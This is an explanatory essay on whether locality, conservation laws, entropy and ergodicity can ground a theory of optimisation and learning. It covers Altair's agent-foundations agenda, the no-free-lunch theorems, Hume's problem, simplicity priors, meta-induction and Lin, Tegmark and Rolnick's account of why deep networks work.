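# Can locality, energy conservation, entropy and ergodicity ground a theory of optimisation and learning?

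## What would it mean to ground optimisation and learning in physics?

Optimisation, in the broad sense, happens when a system ends up in a small set of states out of many possible ones. For example, a thermostat brings a cold room and a hot one to the same temperature. Learning happens when a system changes in response to data and afterwards predicts or acts better. Mathematicians can study both without mentioning matter, since a procedure for finding the lowest point of a function works the same on paper as on a chip. But every known optimiser and learner, whether bacterium, brain or data centre, is a physical object in a world where direct influences reach only what is nearby and total energy stays fixed. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists have tried in several ways to connect such facts to optimisation and learning, and they do not always mean the same kind of connection.

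Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, works on agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is, so that people can work out how agents may act and how to build safe ones. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he lists as an open problem whether certain properties of our universe "help us develop a richer theory of optimization and agents", and names four: locality, conservation of energy, non-decrease in entropy, and ergodicity.

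Altair wants a theory of optimisers because of AI. He points out in the comments that the arguments that AI could be an existential risk are older than useful neural networks. These arguments are intuitive and rest on general properties of intelligence and agency. He thinks the intuition is good enough to establish that they are correct, but not good enough to help anyone build a safe system, so he is looking for a formal version. He hopes this will provide, among other things, a theory of containment. Optimisation is a potential to change the future, a little like potential energy, and it should be possible in principle to confine that potential to a limited domain. Agents are harder to contain because, according to *Agents are dangerous*, a page by Dovetail, an agent's general-purpose search can extend to anything its model of the world covers.

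One commenter responded to the agenda with a reading list on physics and learning. It included *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2021), on persistent physical systems as reducers of prediction error; *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu, 2020), on energy-harvesting devices as learners; and *Towards a theory of machine learning* (Vanchurin, 2020), on thermodynamic laws for neural networks. In a separate online discussion about whether any non-trivial physical laws govern agents, a sceptic argued that physical laws describe either single particles or very large numbers of them. In the sceptic's view, these laws limit what an agent can do (it cannot expand faster than light, for instance) but leave open what happens at medium scales, where agents do nearly everything.

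These two answers conflict less than they seem to, because "physics grounds learning" can mean several different things. Separating them takes some vocabulary.

### States, information and regularities

The *state space* of a system is the set of all states it could be in. Two coins on a table have four possible states. The system's *dynamics* is the rule that takes each state to the next. *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)*, an online notebook, explains that the rule must give every state a successor, but two states may share one. For example, "turn over the left coin" gives each state a different successor, while "put both coins heads up" sends all four to the same state.

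That second rule makes the table an *optimising system* because it moves from a wide range of starting states to a small target set, even when disturbed. If someone flips a coin, the next step corrects it. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Dovetail's *Optimization* uses a looser one, which only requires the system to climb some ordering of its states, and adds that the achievement can be measured in bits whenever the states have probabilities. If the four arrangements are equally likely, reaching the one with two heads is worth $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

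Now let someone toss the coins, and suppose some hidden magnetism makes them agree nine times in ten, though each coin alone is fair. Two heads and two tails then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed results 0.05 each. The *entropy* of a distribution, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how uncertain the outcome is. A single fair coin has 1 bit. The pair has

$$H = -2\,(0.45 \log_2 0.45) - 2\,(0.05 \log_2 0.05) \approx 1.47 \text{ bits},$$

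where two unconnected coins would have 2. The missing 0.53 bits is the *mutual information* between the coins, meaning how much knowledge of one reduces the entropy of the other. It is easy to check this directly. Once the left coin has landed heads, the right one is heads with probability 0.9, and a 90/10 coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits, down from 1.

Someone who wrongly believes the coins are independent will give each outcome a probability of 0.25. The *KL divergence* measures how far a distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$: $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log_2 (p/q)$, which is zero only when the two are equal. With the true distribution as $p$ and the mistaken one as $q$, the divergence is again 0.53 bits, because mutual information always equals the divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that treats the variables as independent. A learner who discovers the magnetism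 can record the tosses in 0.53 fewer bits per pair, on average, than one who does not.

Four more terms describe what a world, or a process in it, is like.

| Property | Meaning | An example that has it | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | Only nearby parts directly influence each part | A row of dominoes, where each one topples the next | A board on which each square copies some distant square |
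| Conservation law | Some quantity, such as total energy, stays constant | Ideal billiard balls, which trade energy but never lose any | A bank balance that earns interest |
| Stationarity | The statistics do not change over time | Repeated tosses of one coin | Tosses of a coin that slowly wears down on one side |
| Ergodicity | The long-run average along one history equals the average over all possible histories | Repeated tosses of one fair coin | Someone draws a two-headed or a two-tailed coin from a bag and tosses it for ever |

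Repeatedly tossing one coin from the bag of trick coins is a stationary process, but it is not ergodic. Averaged over all histories, half the tosses are heads, but in any single history either all of them are heads or none are. However long someone tosses their coin, they will never see what the other coin would have done. Ergodicity helps a learner, but a stronger form of it may prevent optimisation. Altair discusses ergodicity in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025) because of the theory of how thoroughly a system's dynamics mix its states. If everything must get mixed up, nobody can hold the world in a state they prefer.

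Altair's list also includes the non-decrease of entropy, which the table leaves out. It applies to isolated physical systems. For example, gas from a burst balloon spreads through a sealed room and does not collect in one place again. This is thermodynamic entropy, and its relation to the entropy of coin tosses is less simple than the shared name suggests.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Altair looks at Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. This locality gives the game a "speed of light", since influence can spread at most one cell per step. But the game has no obvious conservation laws, and objects in it often vanish. Different boards can also evolve into the same board, so the current board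 does not determine the past. Other automata have rules that run equally well backwards, and some of those keep the number of live cells constant. A theorist can therefore add or remove a property and see how optimisation changes.

This also eases a tension in Altair's programme. In *Agent foundations* (2025) he calls agency "substrate-independent", as computation is. Turing could work out what computers can do without transistors. If agency is like that, it is a little odd to look for help in the physics of our particular universe. But locality and reversibility are abstract properties that a grid of cells can have as well as a gas, so they can serve as premises in a theorem about agents, whatever the agents are made of.

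Altair sees no use for experiments in his own work. A critic in the comments under that essay argues that without them, nobody can tell whether the mathematics maps onto anything real, and that computation may have been a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal core. Premises from physics partly address this objection because they are true of the actual world, but theorems that use them could still rely on the wrong definition of "agent".

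### Four senses of "ground"

The sceptic about medium scales already grants that physics can *limit* learners. Chen's philosophical introduction *Laws of Physics* (2024) suggests that laws in general govern the world by constraining what is physically possible. A standard example for learners is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to irreversibly record one bit. Fields and colleagues give this minimum as $k_B T \ln 2$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant; at body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Such limits apply to good and bad learners alike, so they cannot explain why any learner succeeds.

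To *explain* success, we need a fact about the world that a learner can exploit. Suppose a program watches a ten-by-ten Game of Life board and tries to work out the rule for one cell near the middle. If the cell's next value might depend on the entire board, there are $2^{100}$ configurations, roughly $10^{30}$, and without some other assumption the program would have to see every one of them. The program can instead assume that only the cell and its eight neighbours matter, which is true because the Game of Life is local. The rule is then a table with $2^9 = 512$ entries, which the program could fill in after watching enough varied boards.

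The sceptic seems to be wrong that physical regularities supply only outer bounds, since that example is not about single particles or astronomical numbers of them. But the sceptic is still partly right, because locality makes the rule learnable for a program that already assumes locality, and does not put that assumption into the program.

A *derivation* would also supply the learner. It would start from matter with certain properties and conclude that something that learns must appear, or probably will. According to the free energy principle, the most ambitious attempt at this, anything that persists as a distinct thing will behave as if it were reducing its own prediction error. The principle's breadth is a difficulty. In the discussion of Altair's agenda, a commenter sympathetic to this way of thinking says that even a rock or a molecule could count as an optimiser. That may be right,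 but it would leave unexplained how a brain differs from a rock, which is most of what people wanted to know.

Physics often provides only *shared mathematics*. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare training a neural network to mechanics. The network moves through the space of its parameters as an object moves through physical space, gradients act like force fields, and training settles at a low point of the loss (the measure of error) as a ball settles in a valley. They also write that the two kinds of system are very different, and expect the sciences to resemble each other because both deal with movement and interaction. Biology can provide equations too. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, finds a common mathematical structure in learning algorithms, optimisation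 methods and natural selection. Borrowed equations can make excellent predictions, but those predictions don't depend on the conservation of physical energy, beyond what is needed to build the computer.

We can use that thought as a rough test of any claimed link, by imagining different physics and asking what else would have to change. If $k_B$ were larger, recording a bit would take more energy. If distant cells on the Life board could directly influence each other, the 512-entry table would stop working. If the free energy principle is a true derivation, we would have no reason to expect anything that looks like inference in a universe without its premises. The equations of gradient descent would not change in any of these cases.

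### The world and the learner

A regularity can belong to the world that a learner studies or to the learner's own dynamics, and the literature often doesn't distinguish the two. Describing a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, as Simon and colleagues do, separates them clearly. The data come from outside the learner, so any structure physics has given them belongs to the world. The learning rule is an equation of motion for the network's parameters, and it need not share any property with the data.

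Locality can be a property of the world or of a learner's dynamics. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A learner's dynamics are local if each synapse changes only with the activity of the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, is not local in this second sense because it carries an error signal from the output back through every layer, but networks trained with it still recognise photographs very well.

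Ergodicity can fail in the world or in the training dynamics, and the two failures look alike. A robot that rolls down a stairwell it cannot climb is in a non-ergodic world. A training run that settles into one region of parameter space and never samples the rest has non-ergodic dynamics, even if its data are well-behaved. A proof that rules out one of these failures does not rule out the other.

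The word "entropy" causes even more confusion. Vanchurin derives a "second law of learning" in which a network's total entropy falls during training, the reverse of the familiar second law. The two laws are compatible because a network in training is an open system and entropy can flow out of it, but Vanchurin's law concerns the network's states, not the world's. At the end of the same paper, Vanchurin raises the possibility that the whole universe is a neural network, and Cunningham, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *The Autodidactic Universe*, propose a cosmology in which the universe learns its own physical laws. If either idea is right, the world and the learner are the same thing. But that is a separate hypothesis, and Vanchurin's numerical experiments, which train small networks on handwritten digits, are evidence about the laws for networks and do little to support the cosmology.

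Some results do connect physics with optimisation and learning legitimately, by stating what joins them. Boyd and colleagues, for instance, work from the principle that a device gains a thermodynamic advantage only if its organisation matches that of its environment. Distinguishing the learner from the world also depends on a physical regularity, locality. Dovetail uses "optimizer" only for a specific region of a system to which one can attribute the system's optimisation, and that attribution requires states with some notion of locality. If everything influenced everything else at once, it would be hard to find any region to call the learner.

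## Can anything be learned without assumptions about the world?

The program that filled in a 512-entry table for the Game of Life had to assume locality before it was given any boards. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind, a claim that the *no-free-lunch theorems* make precise. David Wolpert published the best-known theorem for learning in the 1990s, then proved a companion with William Macready for search, which is optimisation by trying candidates until a good one is found.

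### Counting the possible worlds

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the first theorem with oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: its temperature, colour and smell. That makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds of bowl. She has tried six kinds and disliked them all. The last two kinds could be bad and bad, bad and tasty, tasty and bad, or tasty and tasty. Whatever she predicts, one of these four completions makes both predictions right, two make exactly one right, and one makes both wrong. On average she gets

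$$\frac{2 + 1 + 1 + 0}{4} = 1$$

of the two right, as she would by tossing a coin.

A cleverer strategy wouldn't improve her average. It would be the same whether she predicted "bad" because the first six were bad, or "tasty" for the same reason. This holds for any number of inputs, because an unseen input has each label in exactly half of the completions.

The average gives equal weight to every possible labelling of the inputs. In the more general theorem the labels can be noisy, so each kind of bowl has its own probability of being tasty, and the average treats these probabilities as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every learning algorithm then has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training data, however often each kind of bowl turns up. The theorem also requires a measure of error that treats all wrong answers alike. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction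 as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that this is unreasonable for graded predictions, since 0.9 is a better forecast than 0.1 of something that happens. A weaker version still holds for yes-or-no events. If the error is the distance from the truth, a forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.1 when the event happens and 0.9 when it doesn't, and the two errors add up to 1 for every other forecast too.

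The result also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-back data, while in anti-cross-validation the researcher picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that each method beats the other in equally many possible worlds.

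Suppose someone is searching three boxes, each of which may or may not hold a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. She opens two boxes and can use the first result to choose the second. Whatever her strategy, she finds a prize in six of the eight arrangements, because each of the four possible pairs of results occurs in exactly two arrangements and only one pair has no prize. The general theorem counts only new places, so looking in the same place twice isn't penalised. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that an algorithm that always moves uphill finds low ground as well as one that moves downhill, averaged over all landscapes.

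The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of landscapes, though. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally if and only if shuffling any function's values among the places always produces a function in the set. The set of functions where exactly one box holds a prize meets this condition, but the set of landscapes that never rise or fall steeply doesn't, because shuffling the points of a long gentle slope can create cliffs. They report that only a negligible share of the possible sets meet the condition, and that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

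### What the uniform average assumes

If all 256 labellings of the oatmeal are equally likely, the eight labels behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The mutual information between the six known labels and the two unknown ones is zero, so there is nothing to learn. The theorem then looks much less threatening, since it seems to show only that learning is impossible when the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones.

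Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not claim that all worlds are equally likely. He also proves that the algorithms still have equal average performance over all possible probability distributions on worlds, including those that favour learning. Schurz replies that this applies the same assumption to distributions instead of worlds. Schurz seems to be right, because Wolpert's proof relies on the fact that a uniform average over all distributions again gives every world the same weight.

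But Wolpert has a second point that survives this. It is not enough to say that the real world is non-uniform, because some non-uniform worlds favour anti-cross-validation. He writes the probability that an algorithm $\mathscr{A}$ reaches a performance $\phi$ after $m$ samples as

$$P(\phi \mid \mathscr{A}, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D(f; \mathscr{A}, m),$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that the world poses problem $f$, and $D$ is the probability that the algorithm reaches $\phi$ on that problem. The first factor contains everything about the world and nothing about the algorithm, and the second contains everything about the algorithm. Success depends on how well the two match. A regularity of physics can help only by changing $P(f)$, and only if the algorithm happens to suit the change.

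Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker theorem that needs no average. For every rule that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it fails and another rule succeeds. This is enough to show that every such rule has a bias.

### Hume's problem

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He thought that all such reasoning relies on a principle that nature is uniform, which is nearly the opposite of a uniform distribution over worlds. Logic cannot prove the principle, since a world in which the pattern breaks tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far assumes the principle. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later pointed out that someone who always bets against past patterns could defend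 his method with the same circular reasoning, since the method has always failed and, by its own rule, should therefore succeed next time.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply only to the logical half of Hume's argument, which they strengthen. They leave open where a learner's assumptions could come from, and there are at least three possible sources.

### Simplicity

The first is a preference for simple hypotheses. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Physicists also use it as the algorithmic entropy of a single state. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that an ideal learner should consider every program that could have produced its data, give each a starting weight that halves for each extra bit of length, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. After six bad bowls, "all oatmeal is bad" is a shorter program than "all oatmeal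 is bad except these two kinds". If the exceptions take five more bits to specify, the second hypothesis's starting weight is 1/32 of the first's.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that this preference matches the world. Almost all random strings are incompressible: fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. They prove that if the labels of a dataset of size $n$ are random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ has an average loss (cross-entropy) of at least

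$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log(1/\delta) + c\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\ln C$ is the loss from pure guessing, and $c$ is a constant. The subtracted term is roughly the size of the classifier divided by the size of the dataset, so a classifier can beat guessing only by being big enough to memorise labels. Real datasets are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the size that random labels would need.

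They also found the preference in learners. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, which had not been trained on any data, mostly produced simple sequences. That bias must come from the architecture and how its designers set the starting weights.

A preference for simplicity also comes with a guarantee. With probability $1-\delta$, the error $R$ of a hypothesis $h$ on new data exceeds its error $\hat{R}$ on the training data by at most

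$$\sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $K_p$ is a version of Kolmogorov complexity. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, that is about six percentage points at 99% confidence. The formula doesn't mention the world, which may seem to contradict no free lunch. But it bounds only the gap between the two errors. If the labels are random, no short hypothesis fits the training data in the first place, and the guarantee is true and useless.

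The success of simplicity still depends on a fact about the world. Wolpert objects that people who try to refute his theorems with algorithmic information theory assume a distribution that favours short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that a preference for simplicity can be justified only relative to a chosen model. The datasets are also not a random sample of nature, because people collected most of them hoping that the labels could be predicted.

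### Local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no single principle can justify induction. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so presumably all do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, but it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, so the form cannot explain why only the first is sound. Norton explains the difference with a fact of chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that "all induction is local", meaning local to a subject, not to a region of space.

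This view has some appeal as a description of science. Newton's theory of gravity allowed astronomers to infer an unseen planet, Neptune, from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, and no general rule of induction would have led them to that inference. But the view is less helpful for a learner that starts with very few facts. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) also objects that the main disputes between theories of induction concern the standards and aims of good inference, and that material facts do not settle those.

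### Physical law

Physics might offer assumptions that are more specific than a universal preference for simplicity but more general than facts about particular materials such as wax. Rao and colleagues, in a 1995 response to Wolpert quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, conjectured that our world has strong regularities and that tests of physical theories might eventually yield a reasonable estimate of $P(f)$.

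Bertrand Russell had tried something similar in 1948, when he proposed five postulates to support induction, one of which denied action at a distance. Norton objects that if induction needs this postulate, it must be impossible in any universe that has action at a distance. The requirement does seem too strong, since astronomers inferred Neptune's existence using Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly across empty space. Locality can make learning easier, but learning doesn't depend on it.

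Not all the regularities of physics help learners. Suppose the oatmeal taster gives equal probability to each possible *number* of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, rather than to each labelling. After six bad bowls, she should expect the next to be bad with probability 7/8. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, attributes this kind of assumption to Schurz and says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it, because the successful theory there gives equal weight to each detailed pattern. Schurz denies holding the assumption, and adds that its defenders mean it as a degree of belief, not as a claim about physical frequencies. Wolpert's example is still a useful warning, because in a thin gas at equilibrium the positions of some molecules reveal almost nothing about the positions of the rest. A learner there would be about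 as badly off as a taster who gives every labelling equal probability. However, statistical physics gives equal weight to arrangements of matter under known laws, whereas the no-free-lunch average also covers different possible laws.

### Does physics add anything to simplicity?

Solomonoff's ideal learner needs no built-in physics. If the laws behind its data can be written as a program of $k$ bits, it gives them a weight of at least $2^{-k}$ before seeing any data. When its predictions are used to encode the data, knowing the laws from the start would therefore shorten the code by at most about $k$ bits in total, however much data arrives.

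But nobody can build that learner, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A real learner has to search a limited set of hypotheses in a limited time, so it matters which kind of regularity the world has. Locality and simplicity are also different. The rule "each cell copies the cell on the opposite side of the board" is simple but not local, while a 512-entry table filled in by coin tosses is local but takes about 512 bits to write down. The rule of the Game of Life is both local and simple: a live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes alive with exactly three. Someone who knows only that the rule is local has to fill in the table, but someone who also expects it to be simple could guess it much sooner.

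An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues suggests that simplicity can explain much of a network's success even when the data have no spatial structure. They used convolutional networks, which were designed for images and combine neighbouring pixels first. They gave the networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel, so it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours. The networks still predicted well, and a guarantee based only on their compressibility accounted for most of their performance. This shows that a learner built for locality can succeed on data without it, though locality may still help with photographs, where the networks' design fits the data.

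Physics may also explain why simple hypotheses work so often, which a preference for simplicity cannot do for itself.

### The charge of circularity

People know the laws of physics by induction, so using those laws to support induction looks circular. This is a serious problem for *justifying* learning, but less of a problem for explaining why it succeeds. Biologists use their eyes to find out how eyes work, and this does not make their explanation worse. Similarly, if the world is local, its locality can explain why a bacterium or a network learns, even if no one can prove that the world will still be local tomorrow.

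Norton accepts that justifying any inference requires facts that earlier inferences established, and that those inferences relied on other facts in turn. He argues that this regress is not obviously vicious, because tracing it back is how scientists ordinarily give reasons. He leaves open how the chain ends, perhaps in brute facts of experience, so he has shown at most that the problem might be avoidable.

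Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a conditional justification of learning algorithms instead of an absolute one. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. One such algorithm picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data. If the model contains $|\mathcal{F}|$ hypotheses and the $n$ examples are independent draws from one source, the chosen hypothesis has an expected error within $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{F}|/(2n)}$ of the best in the model. For the Game of Life, locality gives a model of $2^{512}$ possible tables, and 100,000 independently drawn boards bring the algorithm to within about four percentage points of the best table. Without locality, a ten-by-ten board allows $2^{2^{100}}$ rules, and no feasible number of boards makes the bound useful. An algorithm that picks the hypothesis with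 the most errors approaches the worst in the model, which is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm whatever the model is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the question of why anyone should trust the model is Hume's original problem, and that machine learning has neither solved it nor made it worse.

Schurz applies induction to prediction methods instead of events, and calls this *meta-induction*. The meta-inductivist watches a pool of methods, which may include physicists, coin-tossers and clairvoyants, and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, with more weight on those that have done well. With $m$ methods and $n$ rounds, her success rate falls short of the best method's by at most $1.77\sqrt{\ln m / n}$, provided that the measure of error is convex. For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, this is less than three percentage points. The proof assumes nothing about the world, and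 it holds even if some of the methods try to deceive her. Copying only the current leader lacks this guarantee, because a deceiver can start failing as soon as she copies it. Schurz then argues that ordinary induction has so far beaten its rivals, so the meta-inductivist has a reason to keep favouring it. This reason isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction is mathematical.

The guarantee is consistent with no free lunch. The worlds in which meta-induction gains a permanent lead over inferior methods have a total probability of zero under the uniform average, so they don't affect it, although there are infinitely many of them. Wolpert accepts that free lunches of this sort exist, but doubts that this one is much use in science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch between them after each new observation. The guarantee is also only that meta-induction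 will do nearly as well as the best method available to it, so if all the available methods produce only guesses, its predictions will be guesses too.

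## Why does locality make the physical world easier to learn?

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that learners succeed only because the problems they meet are special, and physics may be part of the reason. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) considers a neural network that sorts greyscale photographs of a million pixels into cats and dogs. If each pixel has 256 possible shades, there are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible photographs, and an arbitrary sorting rule needs a separate probability for each of them. Yet networks with a few million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, sort photographs well, so the rule they need must be far from arbitrary. Lin and colleagues argue that this is due to low polynomial order, locality and symmetry, which are all common in physics.

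### Writing probabilities as energies

They begin by taking the logarithm of a probability distribution:

$$H(x) = -\ln p(x), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p(x) = e^{-H(x)}.$$

Physicists call $H$ the *Hamiltonian*, their name for a system's energy as a function of its state. The name fits because, in a body at a fixed temperature $T$, a state with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, so $H$ is the energy in units of $k_BT$, plus a constant. For photographs of cats, $H$ only measures how surprising a photograph is and doesn't correspond to any physical energy. We can rewrite any distribution this way, so the argument depends on the further claim that $H$ is usually simple.

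A network that can compute $H$ can also classify. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph's $H is lower by 2 under the distribution of cat photographs than under that of dog photographs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it shows a cat are $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. The usual last layer of a classifier, the *softmax*, does this calculation, so the earlier layers only have to compute $H$ for each class.

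To see how $H$ can be simple, take 100 binary variables, such as the cells of a ten-by-ten grid, and let each $x_i$ be 0 or 1. Any $H$ is then a polynomial. For only three cells it would be

$$H = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + c_{12}x_1x_2 + c_{13}x_1x_3 + c_{23}x_2x_3 + d\,x_1x_2x_3,$$

with eight coefficients, one for each subset of the cells. For 100 cells there are $2^{100}$. The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant $a$ and leaves $2^{100} - 1$ free numbers.

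Low order means that $H$ has no terms with many variables. The Hamiltonians of physics usually have a degree between 2 and 4, and that of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4. Outside physics, a quantity that is the sum of many small independent effects tends to follow a bell curve, and the $H$ of a bell curve is quadratic. If only single cells and pairs matter on a ten-by-ten grid, there are 100 coefficients for cells and 4,950 for pairs. Locality then removes every pair that is not adjacent, which leaves 90 horizontal and 90 vertical pairs and a total of 280 coefficients. If the same rule also holds everywhere on the grid, three coefficients are enough, one for cells and one for each direction.

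| Assumption about the 100 cells | Numbers needed to specify the distribution |
|---|---|
| None | $2^{100} - 1$, about $10^{30}$ |
| Only single cells and pairs matter | 5,050 |
| Only neighbouring pairs matter | 280 |
| The rule is the same everywhere | 3 |

Most of the reduction in coefficients here comes from low order, but locality matters more as the grid grows. A grid of a million cells needs about 500 billion coefficients if every pair of cells interacts, but only about 3 million if interactions are limited to neighbours.

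When $H$ is local, the ring of cells around a region is a Markov blanket, which means that someone who knows the ring learns nothing more about the region from cells further out. Distant cells can still depend on each other, because if each cell tends to match its neighbours, the agreement can spread across the whole grid, as it does in a magnet.

The laws of physics are local, but they don't guarantee that a dataset has a local $H$. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if someone discards some of a simple system's variables, or records complicated functions of them, the distribution of the resulting data will generally be messy. A camera does both. It flattens a three-dimensional scene, so two adjacent pixels may show a leaf and a mountain twenty kilometres behind it. We therefore have to measure whether the pixels of photographs depend on each other locally.

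### Multiplication and depth

A simple $H$ would be no help if networks needed a vast number of neurons to compute it. Its terms are products, whereas an artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a curved function $\sigma$ to the total. Lin and colleagues show that four neurons are enough to multiply two numbers. The trick depends on the school identity $(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 4uv$. Near a suitable point, any smooth curved function looks like a constant plus a linear term plus a squared term, and the right combination of four neurons cancels all but the squares:

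$$uv \approx \frac{[\sigma(s) + \sigma(-s)] - [\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d)]}{4\sigma_2},$$

where $s = u+v$, $d = u-v$, and $\sigma_2$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$ at that point. The approximation is good for small inputs, so the network shrinks its inputs first and enlarges the answer afterwards. For example, let $\sigma$ be the exponential function, for which $\sigma_2 = 1$. To multiply 3 by 5, divide both by 100, apply the formula to 0.03 and 0.05, and multiply the result by 10,000. The answer is 15.01, and shrinking the inputs further brings it as close to 15 as anyone likes.

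A deep network can multiply 32 numbers by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the 16 results in pairs, and so on. This takes 31 multiplications at four neurons each, or 124 neurons in five layers. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs $2^{32}$ neurons, more than four billion, to do the same to arbitrary accuracy. For $n$ numbers, the deep network uses roughly $4n$ neurons and the single-layer network needs $2^n$.

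This result explains less about depth than it seems to. It applies to continuous inputs. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, their product is 1 only if every input is 1, which a single neuron can check by adding them up. The theorem is also in some tension with the argument from low order. If the Hamiltonians that matter have degree 4 at most, networks rarely need to multiply 32 numbers. Multiplying four numbers takes 16 neurons in one layer or 12 in two, and that small saving is little reason to build deep networks.

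Lin and colleagues' better argument for depth is that the world generates data in stages. Their example is the Planck satellite's map of the early universe. About ten cosmological parameters determine the statistics of density fluctuations (some $10^4$ numbers), which shape the background radiation ($10^8$). Radio noise from our galaxy mixes with that radiation to produce maps of the sky at several frequencies ($10^9$), and the satellite turns those maps into its raw measurements ($10^{12}$). Each stage depends only on the one before. A cosmologist wants to recover the parameters from the measurements, and Lin and colleagues prove that undoing the stages one at a time, in reverse order, can preserve all the information the measurements contain about the parameters. A deep network can use a few layers to undo each stage.

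A network that works in stages can need far fewer connections, even if it only adds and scales. Suppose such a network turns 1,000 inputs into 1,000 outputs, and the outputs depend on only ten combinations of the inputs. To do this in one step, the network needs a million connections. If it computes the ten combinations first, it needs 10,000 connections from the inputs to the combinations and 10,000 from the combinations to the outputs, or 20,000 in total.

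However, the proof only shows that a function for undoing each stage exists, and that function may be very hard to compute. Encryption software also works in simple stages, and its output looks random to anyone without the key. So a hierarchical structure gives deep networks an advantage only if each stage takes little computation to reverse. That is plausible for photographs and has worked for maps of the sky, but it is an additional assumption about the world.

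### From a small class of functions to the right one

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, agree that facts about the world explain why networks generalise, but they doubt that Lin and colleagues have found the right facts. They think the functions that trained networks compute are probably not simple Hamiltonians. They also think a small parameter count doesn't answer the interesting question, which is how training finds functions that can recognise dogs from pixels.

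Lin and colleagues say that their paper covers what networks can express and how efficiently, not how fast they learn, so the objection doesn't refute their theorems. But a rule can be easy to express and still very hard to learn. Suppose someone secretly picks some of 100 switches and wires a lamp to light whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are on. The secret takes only 100 bits to write down, and an engineer could build the device from a row of simple parts, each influencing only the next. Yet gradient descent has almost no chance of learning the rule from random examples. A guess that is wrong about one switch matches the lamp exactly half the time, and so does a guess that is wrong about fifty, so the error doesn't fall as guesses get closer to the right set. Someone who treats the problem as a set of linear equations can find the secret from little more than 100 examples.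 So a local mechanism with few parameters doesn't guarantee that the usual training method will succeed.

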